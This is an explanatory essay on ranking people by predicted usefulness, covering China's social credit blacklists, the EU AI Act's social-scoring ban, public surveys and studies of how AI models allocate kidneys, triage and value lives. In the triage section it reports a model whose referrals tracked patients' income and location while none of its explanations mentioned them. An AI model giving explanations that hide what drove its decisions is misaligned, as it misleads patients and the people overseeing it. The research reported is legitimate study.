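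It may be acceptable for funders to judge the prospects of people who never asked them to. Borrowers and grant applicants ask for this judgment, but MacArthur fellows never apply, and the committee doesn't seem to wrong the people it passes over. Patients could sign a form agreeing to be ranked by usefulness, but that would do little to justify the ranking if they had nowhere else to go. Applying matters more for how an organization uses people's information. Someone who applies to a conference expects the organizers to judge her application, but not to guess her IQ and pass it on to a career adviser.

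A rejected applicant can also try another funder. If five funders each accept one applicant in five and judge independently, an average applicant who tries them all has a 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% chance of getting at least one grant. If all five rely on the same score, the chance falls to 20%. This is a good reason to want many funders with different tastes, and to worry about one AI model advising all of them. But it doesn't explain why it is acceptable to choose researchers by promise and not patients. A country's only science agency may still choose researchers this way, and 
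having five hospitals in a town wouldn't make it acceptable for each of them to choose patients this way.

The best explanation is probably that patients who depend on a public health service have a claim to care based on need, while nobody has a claim to a fellowship. This also explains why it would be wrong to allocate primary school places by expected contribution, even though no child would die without one. If people in mortal danger have a claim on anyone who could easily rescue them, it also explains the case of the donor who can save only one life. Those who deny that strangers have such claims will find Mogensen's diagnosis more convincing.

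A variation on the loan case supports the appeal to claims. Suppose the other borrower on Kiva is a farmer who needs a goat to feed her children, rather than a student of English. Choosing the medical student now seems much more doubtful, although the good is still a loan and the donor is still a stranger. The difference is that the farmer's need is urgent. The stakes therefore matter, because people's claims come from their urgent needs.

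On this view, CEA wronged nobody merely by preferring conference guests who might do more good, and a funder may choose doctoral students by their promise. But children have a claim to the schooling that lets talent show. If a state spent school money on training its most likely medalists, it would be ranking people to decide who gets something it owes to all of them.

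## Social credit systems and the legal ban on social scoring

A state that ranked its citizens by usefulness would remind many people of China's social credit system. China has no single national score that rises with a citizen's good deeds, falls with bad ones and determines who may board a train, although that is the popular picture. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, from the German research institute MERICS, describes the system as fragmented and less digital than people often imagine. "Digitalization" could mean analyzing big data or just uploading spreadsheets. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) reports that different agencies and local governments run separate systems, and that only a limited number of cities rate their residents.

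### Blacklists, company records and local points

The best-known national program for individuals is the court blacklist. China's Supreme People's Court launched it in 2013 to shame people who ignore court rulings, as Cao (2026) explains in *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings*. The online list shows their names and partly obscured identity numbers.

Much of the rest concerns companies. Regulators record each company's fines, tax ratings and environmental violations, and local authorities can combine these records into a "Comprehensive Score". A national standard for that score took effect in June 2025, according to *Comprehensive Score* (Zumholz, 2025).

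Local pilots come closest to the popular picture of social credit. The city of Rongcheng started every resident with 1,000 points. A 2016 rule, since overhauled, deducted 50 points for spreading "harmful information" online and added 40 for winning a national sports or cultural competition (Yang 2022, *China just announced a new social credit law*, MIT Technology Review). One resident lost 950 points in three weeks for repeatedly posting letters about a medical dispute.

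### How a listing works

Suppose a man in China loses a lawsuit and doesn't pay what he owes, so the winner asks the court to enforce the judgment. If the judge finds that the man could pay but won't, the court can blacklist him, normally for two years. He can no longer buy plane tickets, high-speed rail tickets or luxury goods. He also can't serve as a company executive or pay for his children to attend an expensive private school. These restrictions are unrelated to the original dispute and are meant to make his life unpleasant enough that he pays.

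A debtor gets off the list by paying, or by reaching a settlement and keeping to it. The court then has three working days to remove his name. He can also ask the court to correct a mistaken listing. If he evades the restrictions, he risks prosecution. Cao describes a debtor convicted of defying a judgment who took 25 trips abroad and moved money through his in-laws' bank cards. Chinese courts held 4,461 people criminally responsible for this offence in 2025.

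Regulators keep their own lists of "seriously dishonest" people and companies. Under rules in force since April 2026, a serious violation stays public for one to three years and a minor one for at most three months. CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* explains that a company can apply for early removal, known as "credit repair", once it has corrected the violation and a minimum period has passed. If it lies in its application, the lie goes on its record for three years.

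### The 2025 guidelines and the missing law

The central government has tried to limit what local officials can do while extending the system. In March 2025, the General Offices of the CPC Central Committee and the State Council issued *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System*, which allows local governments to rate individuals, but only to inform rewards for trustworthy people. Officials may not use private information or information unrelated to credit. Any measure that takes away rights or adds duties must be based on laws or regulations, and regulators must state how people get on and off a list of serious offenders.

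The same document adds new blacklists for the property market, the internet, the labor market and long-term energy contracts. People on the lists of serious offenders can lose access to government funding, tax breaks and civil service jobs. Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) concluded that the guidelines gave citizens no better protection from state control. That seems a little harsh given the new limits, but those limits depend on officials enforcing them against other officials.

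The guidelines also call for a national social credit law, which China still lacks. A draft published in 2022 didn't define "credit", according to 9DASHLINE's *What's new about China's new (draft) social credit law?* NPC Observer, which tracks Chinese legislation, lists the law among the second-priority projects in a plan that runs to 2028. The law doesn't appear in the NPC Standing Committee's *2026 NPCSC Legislative Plan*, even after a revision in April. For now, the system rests on local regulations, court rules, agency measures and policy documents.

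### Approval and effects

Kostka (2019) surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users for *China's social credit systems and public opinion*. About 80% approved of social credit systems, 19% were neutral and only 1% disapproved. Approval was highest among older people and among wealthier, better-educated and urban respondents, who might expect to benefit from a rating. Most respondents used a commercial scheme such as Sesame Credit, which offers perks like renting without a deposit, but only 7% knew that they were in a government pilot. Many may therefore have had the commercial perks in mind when they said they approved.

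Later research suggests that approval also depends on what people have heard. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), Xu, Kostka and Cao ran an experiment with about 750 students. Telling them that the government could use the system for repression reduced their support, but telling them that the system helped maintain social order didn't increase it.

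Some respondents may also have hidden their views. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) found that over 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly. Support fell to between 50% and 70% when respondents only had to say how many statements on a list they agreed with, which concealed their answer about the party. The study didn't ask about social credit, but its findings are a reason to doubt that only 1% object to social credit.

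The evidence on effects is weaker. According to China Daily's *Blacklist forces 2.5m to comply with court orders* (2018), courts had added 10.59 million people and companies to the list since 2013, and 2.46 million, or 23%, had complied by May 2018. Despite the headline, these figures don't show that the blacklist caused the compliance, because they include no comparison group. Some debtors would have paid anyway, and courts can also seize money from bank accounts.

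The list has since begun to shrink. Top court figures on the trading site Webull show 2.457 million new listings in 2024, down 23.4% from the year before, and 2.821 million removals through credit repair. Cao reports another decline in 2025, which a court official called a "positive signal" that enforcement was working. But the decline may only mean that judges are listing fewer debtors who can't pay. GMT8 Press' *Strictly distinguish between dishonest and incapable persons subject to enforcement* describes the top court's efforts to make judges separate these debtors from those who refuse to pay.

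### What the European Union bans

The European Union's AI Act bans some forms of social scoring in Article 5(1)(c), which has applied since February 2025. The ban covers private companies as well as governments. The conditions are cumulative, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, so a system that fails to meet any one of them is outside the ban:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
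2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time.
3. It does so based on their social behavior or on personal characteristics, whether known, inferred or predicted.
4. The resulting score leads to worse treatment. This treatment must either occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behavior.

Because the last condition can be met in either of two ways, a score that used only relevant data could still be illegal if the treatment was disproportionate, and a mild penalty could be illegal if the data came from an unrelated part of life.

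The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a welfare agency that predicts benefit fraud from apparently unrelated facts, such as social media behavior or a spouse's nationality. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* calls the Commission's reading of the bans notably broad. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the article means.

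Since August 2025, regulators have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined, so a public hospital may face less financial risk than a private one. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems but left the social scoring ban unchanged.

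### Ranking patients under the ban

Suppose a European hospital used an AI to rank patients by expected contribution, drawing on their tax, school and medical records, and a welfare office ranked people who applied for housing support in the same way. Most of the conditions would be easy to establish:

| Condition | Is it met? |
|---|---|
| An AI system is in use | Yes |
| It evaluates people over time | Yes, if it draws on years of records. Arguable for a single check at admission |
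| It uses behavior or personal characteristics | Yes, and the ban explicitly includes predicted characteristics |
| The score leads to worse treatment | Yes, if staff follow the ranking. Arguable if it is one consideration among many |
| The treatment occurs in an unrelated context | Yes, if school grades or tax records affect care. Arguable if the hospital uses its own staff roster |
| Or the treatment is unjustified or disproportionate | Arguable |

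Having a doctor approve every decision would probably not help the hospital's case if doctors nearly always followed the ranking. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under EU data protection law if a lender relies heavily on the score. The case concerned a different law, but a judge could reason similarly about a hospital.

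With only one dose, treating the surgeon first means A goes without. This could count as unfavorable treatment even if the hospital says it punishes nobody and merely treats the more useful patient first, because under the Commission's guidelines, favoring some people can amount to treating others unfavorably.

The most difficult question is whether the ranking is disproportionate to people's behavior. The wording suits a penalty, which can be too severe for what someone did. A has done nothing wrong, so A's lawyer could argue that A's behavior can't justify any worse treatment. The hospital could answer that saving five more lives justifies its choice, whatever A did. A judge would then have to settle much the same disagreement as the one between Brock and the maximizer. A's lawyer would do better to rely on the unrelated context, because a court could then rule against the hospital without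 deciding whether saving five more lives was a good enough reason.

Priority for key workers would be much more likely to be allowed. The Act's preamble says the ban shouldn't affect lawful evaluations of people for a specific purpose. If a law gave intensive care nurses the first vaccines in an epidemic, a hospital could identify them from its roster without building a profile of anyone's life. The legal distinction would then be close to the one many ethicists draw between a person's value for a specific task and their general value to society.

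Even if the ban didn't apply, the hospital would still be subject to the rest of the Act, which classes AI as high-risk when it is used for emergency triage or to decide who is eligible for essential public benefits. But these rules apply only to AI. A committee of seven citizens that ranked patients by social worth with pencil and paper, as in Seattle, would not violate Article 5(1)(c), even if it reached the same decisions.

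### Looking back and looking forward

Social credit mostly concerns what people and companies have already done. Shenzhen's rules, for example, define it in terms of compliance with legal obligations (Shenzhen Justice Bureau's *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on Social Credit* (2025)). Ranking people by impact concerns what will happen if they get help. Both use past records, but a welfare-maximizing AI would treat an unpaid debt only as evidence about the future, whereas a court treats it as the reason for a penalty.

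The two approaches can therefore rank the same people in opposite orders. A surgeon who refuses to pay a court judgment belongs on the blacklist, while a retired bus driver who has never broken a rule doesn't. But if both needed the last dose of a medicine, a welfare-maximizing AI would probably give it to the surgeon.

The court and the hospital also withhold things for different reasons. A court that stops a debtor from buying a train ticket isn't saving the seat for a more deserving passenger, and the seat may stay empty. The hospital withholds the dose from A so that someone else can have it. This counts in the maximizer's favor, since A's loss directly makes possible a benefit to others. But the blacklist would be empty if everyone obeyed the courts, whereas someone always comes last in a ranking, however well everyone behaves.

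The debtor also knows what he did and how to put it right, whereas the retired driver can't raise his rank by correcting a wrong, because he did nothing wrong. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter et al., 2020) describes a score with a similar problem. Austria's employment service had a model that predicted jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups. The service planned to concentrate expensive support on the middle group, where it expected the money to make the most difference. A published version of the model gave women a lower score than otherwise similar men, and lowered it further for women, but not men, who had caring duties. A woman could not raise her score by obeying a rule, and an appeal would have meant disputing a prediction about her future.

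Despite these differences, some of the worries about social credit carry over. A blacklisting for one broken obligation can affect someone's travel, work and children's schooling. A general score for expected contribution could spread in the same way, from hospital beds to housing and grants, because reusing a score takes less work than estimating each person's impact anew for each decision. A strict maximizer would object to this, since the person who would do most good with a hospital bed may not be the one who would do most good with a grant, but officials working to a deadline might accept it.

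Both also pressure people to conform, but the pressure from an impact score could be harder to escape. A debtor who pays what he owes can otherwise live as he likes. But almost anything a person does affects other people's welfare, so no one could ever contribute enough to stop thinking about the score.

Whoever defines "contribution" would also have considerable power. The Rongcheng resident lost points because officials counted letters about a medical dispute as misconduct. With an impact score, officials could deduct points without accusing anyone of misconduct, by estimating that public complaints make patients avoid hospitals and subtracting the expected harm. A maximizer could reply that complaints also lead hospitals to fix their mistakes, and so should raise the score. Both effects are plausible and hard to measure, so the score would depend heavily on who chose the figures.

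The contrast between judging past behavior and predicting future behavior may also be fading in China. In an October 2026 article reported by IANS, Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, argues that rating systems already turn people's activities into scores that officials use to predict behavior. Lin warns that the ratings can affect healthcare and lending, and that with AI and weak oversight they could become a tool of surveillance. But one of Lin's examples, a platform in Anhui province, combines government data to find people on low incomes so that they can get welfare payments. It also sorts citizens by algorithm, but it selects those who need help, whether or not helping them would benefit anyone else.

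## What the public and current AI models choose

A hospital that ranked patients by how much good they were expected to do would need the public to tolerate the ranking. Surveys suggest that people mostly dislike the idea, but their answers vary a good deal with the kind of usefulness. Researchers have also begun testing how AI models make such choices, since these models already help with medical advice and triage.

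### Contributors and parents

Mogensen cites two surveys about giving priority to people who contribute to society. In *Allocating scarce resources* (1992), the psychologists Skitka and Tetlock had people rate ways of setting priorities from −8 (extremely inappropriate) to +8 (extremely appropriate). Giving priority for contributions to the community averaged −2.18, which is fairly mild disapproval.

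*Social preferences for the inclusion of indirect benefits* (McKie and Richardson, 2011) found much firmer opposition in Australia. When asked whether public health services should give priority to people who contribute more to society, 87% of respondents strongly disagreed. Only 39.2% strongly disagreed with giving priority to parents of young children. Mogensen's argument about merit predicts this difference.

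"Contributing to society" could describe either a retired volunteer who has earned some gratitude or a trainee nurse who will soon be saving lives, and only the nurse's case is about future impact. Some of the 87% may have been rejecting the idea that good citizens deserve better care, and might have answered differently about a surgeon with five patients waiting for her.

### Doctors, executives and key workers

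*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018) used an online game to collect about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. In the game, a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the player decides who dies. Players mostly saved humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. They spared doctors and executives somewhat more often than ordinary adults. They spared homeless people less often than ordinary adults, and criminals less often than dogs.

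Sparing doctors because they save lives would reflect a preference for instrumental impact. But favoring executives over homeless people looks more like deference to status, and the treatment of criminals looks like a judgment about what they deserve. The game recorded choices without reasons, so its data can't separate these motives. The players were also volunteers, many of them young men, and they had no way to say that the car should ignore such differences. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) added an option to treat people equally, and most participants chose it for features such as sex and social status.

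People were much more willing to favor useful workers when allocating Covid-19 vaccines. In *Citizens from 13 countries share similar preferences for COVID-19 vaccine allocation priorities*, Duch and colleagues (2021) asked 15,536 adults to compare pairs of possible recipients who differed in five ways, including job, income and medical risk. Respondents favored health workers and people at high risk, much as official plans did, but they also favored a broad range of other key workers. They also gave priority to people with lower incomes, whereas a welfare maximizer that counted tax revenue as a benefit would favor high earners. Preferences were similar in most of the countries and across levels of education, income and political views.

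These answers fit key-worker priority better than they fit either a general ranking by usefulness or a ban on considering usefulness. But respondents may have considered more than usefulness. A bus driver couldn't work from home, and people may have thought society owed her protection. For most people, waiting a few months for a vaccine is also a much smaller loss than going without a ventilator.

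### Advisers who add up the benefits

Even people who accept a utilitarian decision may not want an AI to make it. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants. Participants read moral dilemmas along with advice from a human or an AI, and said how much they trusted the adviser. They trusted AI advisers less than human ones, and trusted both kinds less when the advice was utilitarian. They also expected AI to be utilitarian. Participants who agreed with an AI's advice still expected to disagree with it more in future than with a human who had given the same advice.

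A welfare-maximizing AI would therefore start with two disadvantages. But the distrust was strongest in dilemmas about directly harming someone to save others, and giving the surgeon the dose doesn't directly harm A. Distrust of an adviser in a story is also weak evidence that people would avoid a hospital.

How much these surveys matter morally depends on the objection to ranking people. Mogensen's objection concerns what a ranking would express, which depends partly on how people understand it, so evidence that they find it insulting bears directly on whether it is wrong. The fairness objection doesn't depend on public opinion. If A has as strong a claim to the dose as the surgeon, A still has it even if 87% of people would put the surgeon first. A maximizer would count public opposition against a ranking and weigh it against the lives the ranking might save. Neither critics nor maximizers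 should treat a majority view as proof, especially when adding one more option to a questionnaire can change it.

### Patients with dependents

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people in choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. The 14 pairs of patients differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. Nine pairs differed in only one of these, and the other five required a trade-off. The researchers gave each model every pair 60 times, in the order the human participants had seen them. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, several versions of Gemini and DeepSeek, and two other open models.

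The models mostly agreed with the human majority on age and drinking, preferring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They disagreed with one another when the patients differed only in number of dependents. GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models preferred the patient with more dependents, as most people did. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent. Even the models that agreed with most people on dependents alone disagreed with them when the patients also differed in age or drinking.

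Having dependents is the closest thing in the experiment to instrumental impact, because other people stand to lose if the patient dies. The disagreement suggests that these models had no shared policy on whether to count the harm to dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku's preference for patients without dependents is harder to explain. It can't have been maximizing total welfare in any ordinary sense, since nothing in the profiles suggested that having dependents made a patient less useful.

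People also disagreed with each other much more than each model disagreed with itself. On average, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of each model's answers. Asking one model 60 times is more like questioning one person 60 times than polling 60 people, but this is the right comparison for a hospital system that uses a single model. Sixty doctors might disagree about whether it matters that a patient has three children, while a single model would give nearly the same answer for every such patient.

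The models rarely chose to flip a coin when the researchers added that option. Fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions brought the models closer to people's choices and made them express more indecision, though they still didn't match people's uncertainty.

### Blame without consequences

In a later experiment, models chose to decide at random most of the time. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. In the main scenarios, two patients need a kidney. Patient B has a history of heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet, and patient A doesn't. Participants rated B's responsibility from 1 to 5 and then chose whether to treat A, treat B or decide at random.

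The models and the human participants gave B almost the same average rating for responsibility for the behavior, 4.43 and 4.42. But most people gave the kidney to A, while the models usually chose to allocate it at random and called it unfair to decide based on B's behavior. Extended reasoning brought most models' responsibility ratings closer to people's, but if anything made random allocation more common. The pattern also appeared in versions about lung cancer treatment and hip replacement.

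This evidence concerns blame, not usefulness. A system could refuse to punish a smoker and still save a surgeon because of the patients she would go on to treat, as a strict maximizer would.

It is also unclear why models that rarely flipped a coin in one kidney experiment did so by default in the other. Newer models may behave differently. The wording may also matter. In the later scenarios, A was described as getting the treatment because of B's "negative attribute", and the models were asked whether this was fair. That question draws more attention to discrimination than a bare list of ages and drinking habits does.

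### Equal shares and committees

Models also leaned toward equality in a study of dilemmas about rare diseases. For *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) built 208 cases in which doctors could defend either of two actions, but each sacrificed an important value. GPT-4.1 drafted the cases from medical databases, and reviewers with medical or biomedical backgrounds checked them. Eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then had to pick an action.

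All 11 models favored justice over benefiting the patient, avoiding harm and respecting the patient's wishes. The researchers divided justice into helping those in greatest need, correcting disadvantage, sharing resources equally and producing the most total benefit. The models overwhelmingly favored equal sharing over need. A maximizer would object to this, and so would Broome, who thinks equal treatment is fair only when people's claims are equally strong.

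The models' answers also depended on who was described as making the decision. They favored justice when a committee had the final say, but gave more weight to the patient's benefit when clinicians decided and to the patient's wishes when patients did. A hospital could therefore get different advice about the same patient by changing only who it says will decide. Committees made the decision in about 60% of the cases, so the mix of cases may explain part of the overall preference for justice.

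### Giving work to the productive

The experiment that comes closest to testing productivity uses AI models as recipients instead of people. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 leading models assign tasks to 12 smaller models of very different ability. Each task stood for a chance to work, so a recipient's welfare was the number of tasks it received. The community's return was the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing them. Giving the work to the strongest recipients raised the return but left the others with little.

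The researchers concluded that most of the models were utilitarian by default, because they favored productivity even though this led to severe inequality. The Gini coefficients of their allocations ranged from 0.36 to 0.59, compared with 0.18 for assigning tasks at random. But the models weren't very good utilitarians. None achieved a return above 70, while a simple rule that gave tasks to the recipients with the best records achieved 122. Grok 4's return was 35, barely better than the 34 from random assignment and worse than the 39 from taking turns, and its allocation was far less equal than either. One likely reason for the low returns is that the models could see only the last three rounds, which made it hard to learn who was productive.

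People usually think it reasonable to give work to whoever does it well, so we can learn little from these results about who should get a kidney. The results' sensitivity to small changes is more worrying. Limiting the length of the models' answers shifted their choices further toward productivity, and putting threats or temptations in the prompt shifted them toward equality.

### Exchange rates between lives

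The most widely discussed claim about how AI models value people comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The researchers worked out this rate from thousands of simpler choices rather than asking the model for it directly.

They first gave a model two descriptions of the world, such as a certain number of people in one country being saved from a terminal illness and a different number being saved in another. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question with the options in both orders, which gave a probability that the model would choose x over y. They then fitted a utility to every outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ², so that the utilities matched these probabilities as closely as possible:

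P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ converts a difference into a probability. If the two averages are equal, Φ gives 50%, and it approaches 100% as x pulls ahead. Next, the researchers fitted a curve for each country X, showing how utility rises with the number of lives saved, N:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

The exchange rate is the ratio of lives at which two countries' curves give the same utility. If the slope a is the same for both, the number of American lives equal to one Japanese life is

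e^((b_Japan − b_US)/a).

A high rate doesn't have to mean a strong preference, because the rate depends on the gap between the countries divided by the slope, a. Take an invented example in which every variance is 1. If a is 1 and the gap is 2.3, the rate is about ten, and the model picks the Japanese option about 95% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal. If a is 0.2 and the gap is 0.46, the rate is again about ten, but the model picks the Japanese option only 63% of the time. So "ten lives for one" can describe either a strong preference or a weak one in a model whose choices depend little on the number of lives.

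Among countries, GPT-4o placed Nigeria, Pakistan and India at the top and Germany, Britain and the United States at the bottom, roughly the reverse of what Beckstead's reasoning about productivity would suggest. The researchers also compared named individuals by years of healthy life, with Malala Yousafzai first and Vladimir Putin last. That could reflect a forecast of what each would do with more years, or approval of one and disapproval of the other, and the method can't distinguish between these explanations.

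### Reworded prompts and neutral answers

Critics doubted that the model had interpreted the question as a choice about whom to save. It was asked which state of the world it "would prefer", so it might have been comparing two pieces of news. News that an American has recovered from malaria also reveals that someone in the United States had malaria, which is unusual and worrying. In Nigeria, where malaria is common, a recovery is simply good news. Someone could therefore prefer the Nigerian news without thinking that American lives matter less.

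One critic reran the experiment with the released code and got an exchange rate of about six American lives for one Japanese life. When he spelled out that the people in the other option would die, that rate fell to 1.7, and the rate between Christian and atheist lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4. Mazeika replied that the team had meant to compare states of the world, but agreed that the paper should have been clearer. He also reported that letting models reason before answering brought the rates much closer to one to one. Some later models may still value lives unevenly. An informal rerun with a similar method found only one model that valued lives roughly equally across race and sex.

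*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o rated its preference between the same countries on two scales. It favored some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included one.

Defenders of forced choice have a reasonable answer to this apparent refutation of the exchange rates. An indifferent model should pick each option about half the time once researchers average over both orders of the options, and GPT-4o didn't. If someone says he has no preference between two job candidates but hires the same sort of person nine times out of ten, his hiring record is better evidence of his preferences than what he says. A model's neutral answer might likewise be a trained habit of politeness.

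When *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the options "equal preference" and "depends", between 48.2% and 100% of their stated preferences were neutral, so forced choices produce decisive-looking answers that many models would otherwise avoid. But *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports that in tests of social bias, a neutral option rarely changed the results by more than five percentage points, and how often a model abstained was a poor guide to how biased its other answers were. An allocator with one dose must also still give it to someone, and unless it draws lots, even a slight preference will decide who gets it.

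### The same question in a different setting

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested whether a model's exchange rates between outcomes stay the same when it compares them during another task. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared 50 outcomes, such as averting one death in a given region or receiving a sum of money. They made these comparisons with no stated task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason before choosing.

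The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed across settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings. The rates were much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, so an outcome worth four of another in one setting could be worth almost ten in a different one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median factor was 3.68. Comparing the highest and lowest of five values exaggerates the usual difference, and the typical factor between two settings was about 1.55. But rankings among outcomes that involved human lives, which matter most for allocation, were some of the least stable.

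Results from the version with no stated task often differed more from the other versions' results than those did from each other, so that version wasn't a neutral baseline. A safety test that asks questions without stating a task may therefore be a poor guide to what a model would do while managing a waiting list.

The fitted utilities may not affect what models do, either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes an experiment on whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly, such as saving 60 people in one country instead of another. In 8,400 blind comparisons, work done for higher-ranked outcomes did not detectably differ in quality from work done for lower-ranked ones. This is evidence against treating the utilities as hidden goals, but weaker evidence about how models allocate help, since a model that does its best work whatever is at stake may still have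 to put one patient ahead of another.

Models also don't always rank people in a coherent order. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three models compare pairs of people who needed housing or emergency care. They then counted circles, in which a model puts A before B, B before C, and C before A. A system that scored everyone by V(i) and applied the scores without error would never produce a circle. Llama's choices contained the fewest circles, but Qwen's rankings changed least when the researchers repeated the process, so a hospital that checked only one kind of consistency could choose a model that does worse on the other.

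### An untested question

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a leading 2026 model favors patients who are more useful to others when need and prognosis are equal. The closest test of newer models varied patients' wealth instead. In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described the same symptoms of possible pressure on the brain to three models and changed only what the patient said about insurance, work or housing. All three models sent poorer patients to the emergency room more often. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent 73% of patients in public housing, compared with 23% of those in a "nicer" part of the city. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent every uninsured patient and 63% of those with private insurance from a job in finance.

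A system that favored high earners for their taxes would do the opposite. But sending one patient to the emergency room didn't take a place from another, so the models never had to choose between people. Wong suggests the models may have assumed that poorer patients couldn't easily see a doctor later.

Gemini referred patients from poor areas more often (75.1% vs. 63.7%), even when they gave only a ZIP code, and none of its 2,100 explanations mentioned income or location. Telling it to ignore where patients lived and what they did for work roughly halved the gap. Signs of a person's usefulness could also influence a model's choices without appearing in its explanations.

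To test models directly, researchers could put two equally sick patients, one of them the surgeon, into a realistic hospital record, let the model treat either one or draw lots, and vary how many people depend on her. They could then replace the surgeon with a high earner whose taxes would do as much good in total. A maximizer would give the surgeon and the high earner the same priority, while a model that gave priority only to key workers would favor only the surgeon. The researchers should also include a version in which a colleague is free to do all the surgeon's operations, so that saving her would save no one else. A model that still put her first would be responding to her job title.

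## Ways to limit how an AI uses predicted impact

A developer or hospital can choose how much a patient's usefulness should count instead of accepting whatever rule a model follows. The EU's ban on social scoring excludes some choices but leaves many open. Six possible rules don't all give the same result, even in a simple case.

Suppose a hospital has one course of treatment. Patient A would gain 10 years of life from it, and nobody else would benefit. Patient B would gain 8 years, and her recovery would also bring other people benefits worth 30 life-years. Of those 30, 5 come from her driving neighbors to dialysis and 25 from the jobs and taxes her bakery provides.

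| Rule | A's score | B's score | Who gets the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything | 10 | 8 + 30 = 38 | B |
| Count direct benefits only | 10 | 8 | A |
| Use impact only to break ties | 10 | 8 | A, since there is no tie |
| Cap impact at 1 life-year | 10 | 8 + 1 = 9 | A |
| Count only benefits of the same kind (health) | 10 | 8 + 5 = 13 | B |
| Lottery weighted by capped value | 10 | 9 | A with a 53% chance, B with a 47% chance |

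### What each rule gives up

A welfare maximizer would count everything. This rule isn't very sensitive to error in this case, because it would favor A only if the estimate of 30 were more than 15 times too high. But it doesn't protect A, since a large enough benefit to other people can outweigh any loss to A.

Counting only direct benefits suits people who think a patient's claim depends on what the treatment would do for that patient. In this case it gives up 28 life-years. It also leaves out contagion. Suppose two people have tuberculosis, and one of them shares a bedroom with four children. Treating her would protect the children she would otherwise infect, but the rule excludes this indirect benefit because they don't receive the drug, and few public health officials would accept that.

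If the AI uses impact only as a tiebreaker, A never loses a longer life for the sake of B's customers. Broome would object that a coin toss is fairest in a tie, because the patients' claims are equal. The hospital also has to decide how close counts as a tie, since software that estimates benefits to the day will almost never find an exact one.

Suppose an AI considers patients' usefulness to others only to break ties, and treats gains less than two years apart as tied. Three patients would gain 10, 8.5 and 7 years, and those who would gain less are more useful to others. The AI would choose the second patient over the first and the third over the second, but the first over the third, because three years is too big a gap for a tie. Rounding every gain to the nearest five years would prevent such circles, but then a patient who would gain 7.6 years would tie with the first patient, while one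 who would gain 7.4 would lose.

A cap suits someone who thinks impact matters but doesn't want it to dominate. It handles long shots well, since the biologist with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a great discovery would get 1 extra life-year for it instead of 100. But the result depends on the cap, with A favored below 2 and B favored above 2.

A cap also can't give the surgeon priority over two ordinary patients without doing the same for the high earner. If each patient's life is worth 40 years, a cap of 1 year gives the surgeon and the high earner 41 years each. Two ordinary patients total 80, so they take priority over either one, and the surgeon's five patients die. A cap above 40 years would save the surgeon, but also the high earner, whose taxes were worth 114 years.

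Counting only benefits of the same kind separates them, unless taxes count as a health benefit because they pay for hospitals. This rule reflects the idea that medicine should serve health, but it gives up the 25 life-years from B's bakery. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide which benefits are of the same kind. If only benefits to people with B's disease count, her score falls to 8 and A gets priority. If her employees' wages keep them healthier and that counts too, her score rises above 13.

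The lottery comes from Broome's theory. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) adapts the theory for algorithms. In its simplest version, each person's chance equals their claim divided by the sum of everyone's claims.

If claims depend only on direct benefit, A's chance is 10/18, or about 56%. Adding B's capped impact reduces it to 10/19, or about 53%. A strict follower of Broome would object even to that small change, because B's usefulness to others isn't something the hospital owes to B. A maximizer would object much more strongly. The expected benefit is

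10/19 × 10 + 9/19 × 38 ≈ 23.3 life-years,

compared with 38 for simply treating B. It is even slightly less than the 24 from a plain coin toss, because the weights favor the patient whose treatment does less good overall.

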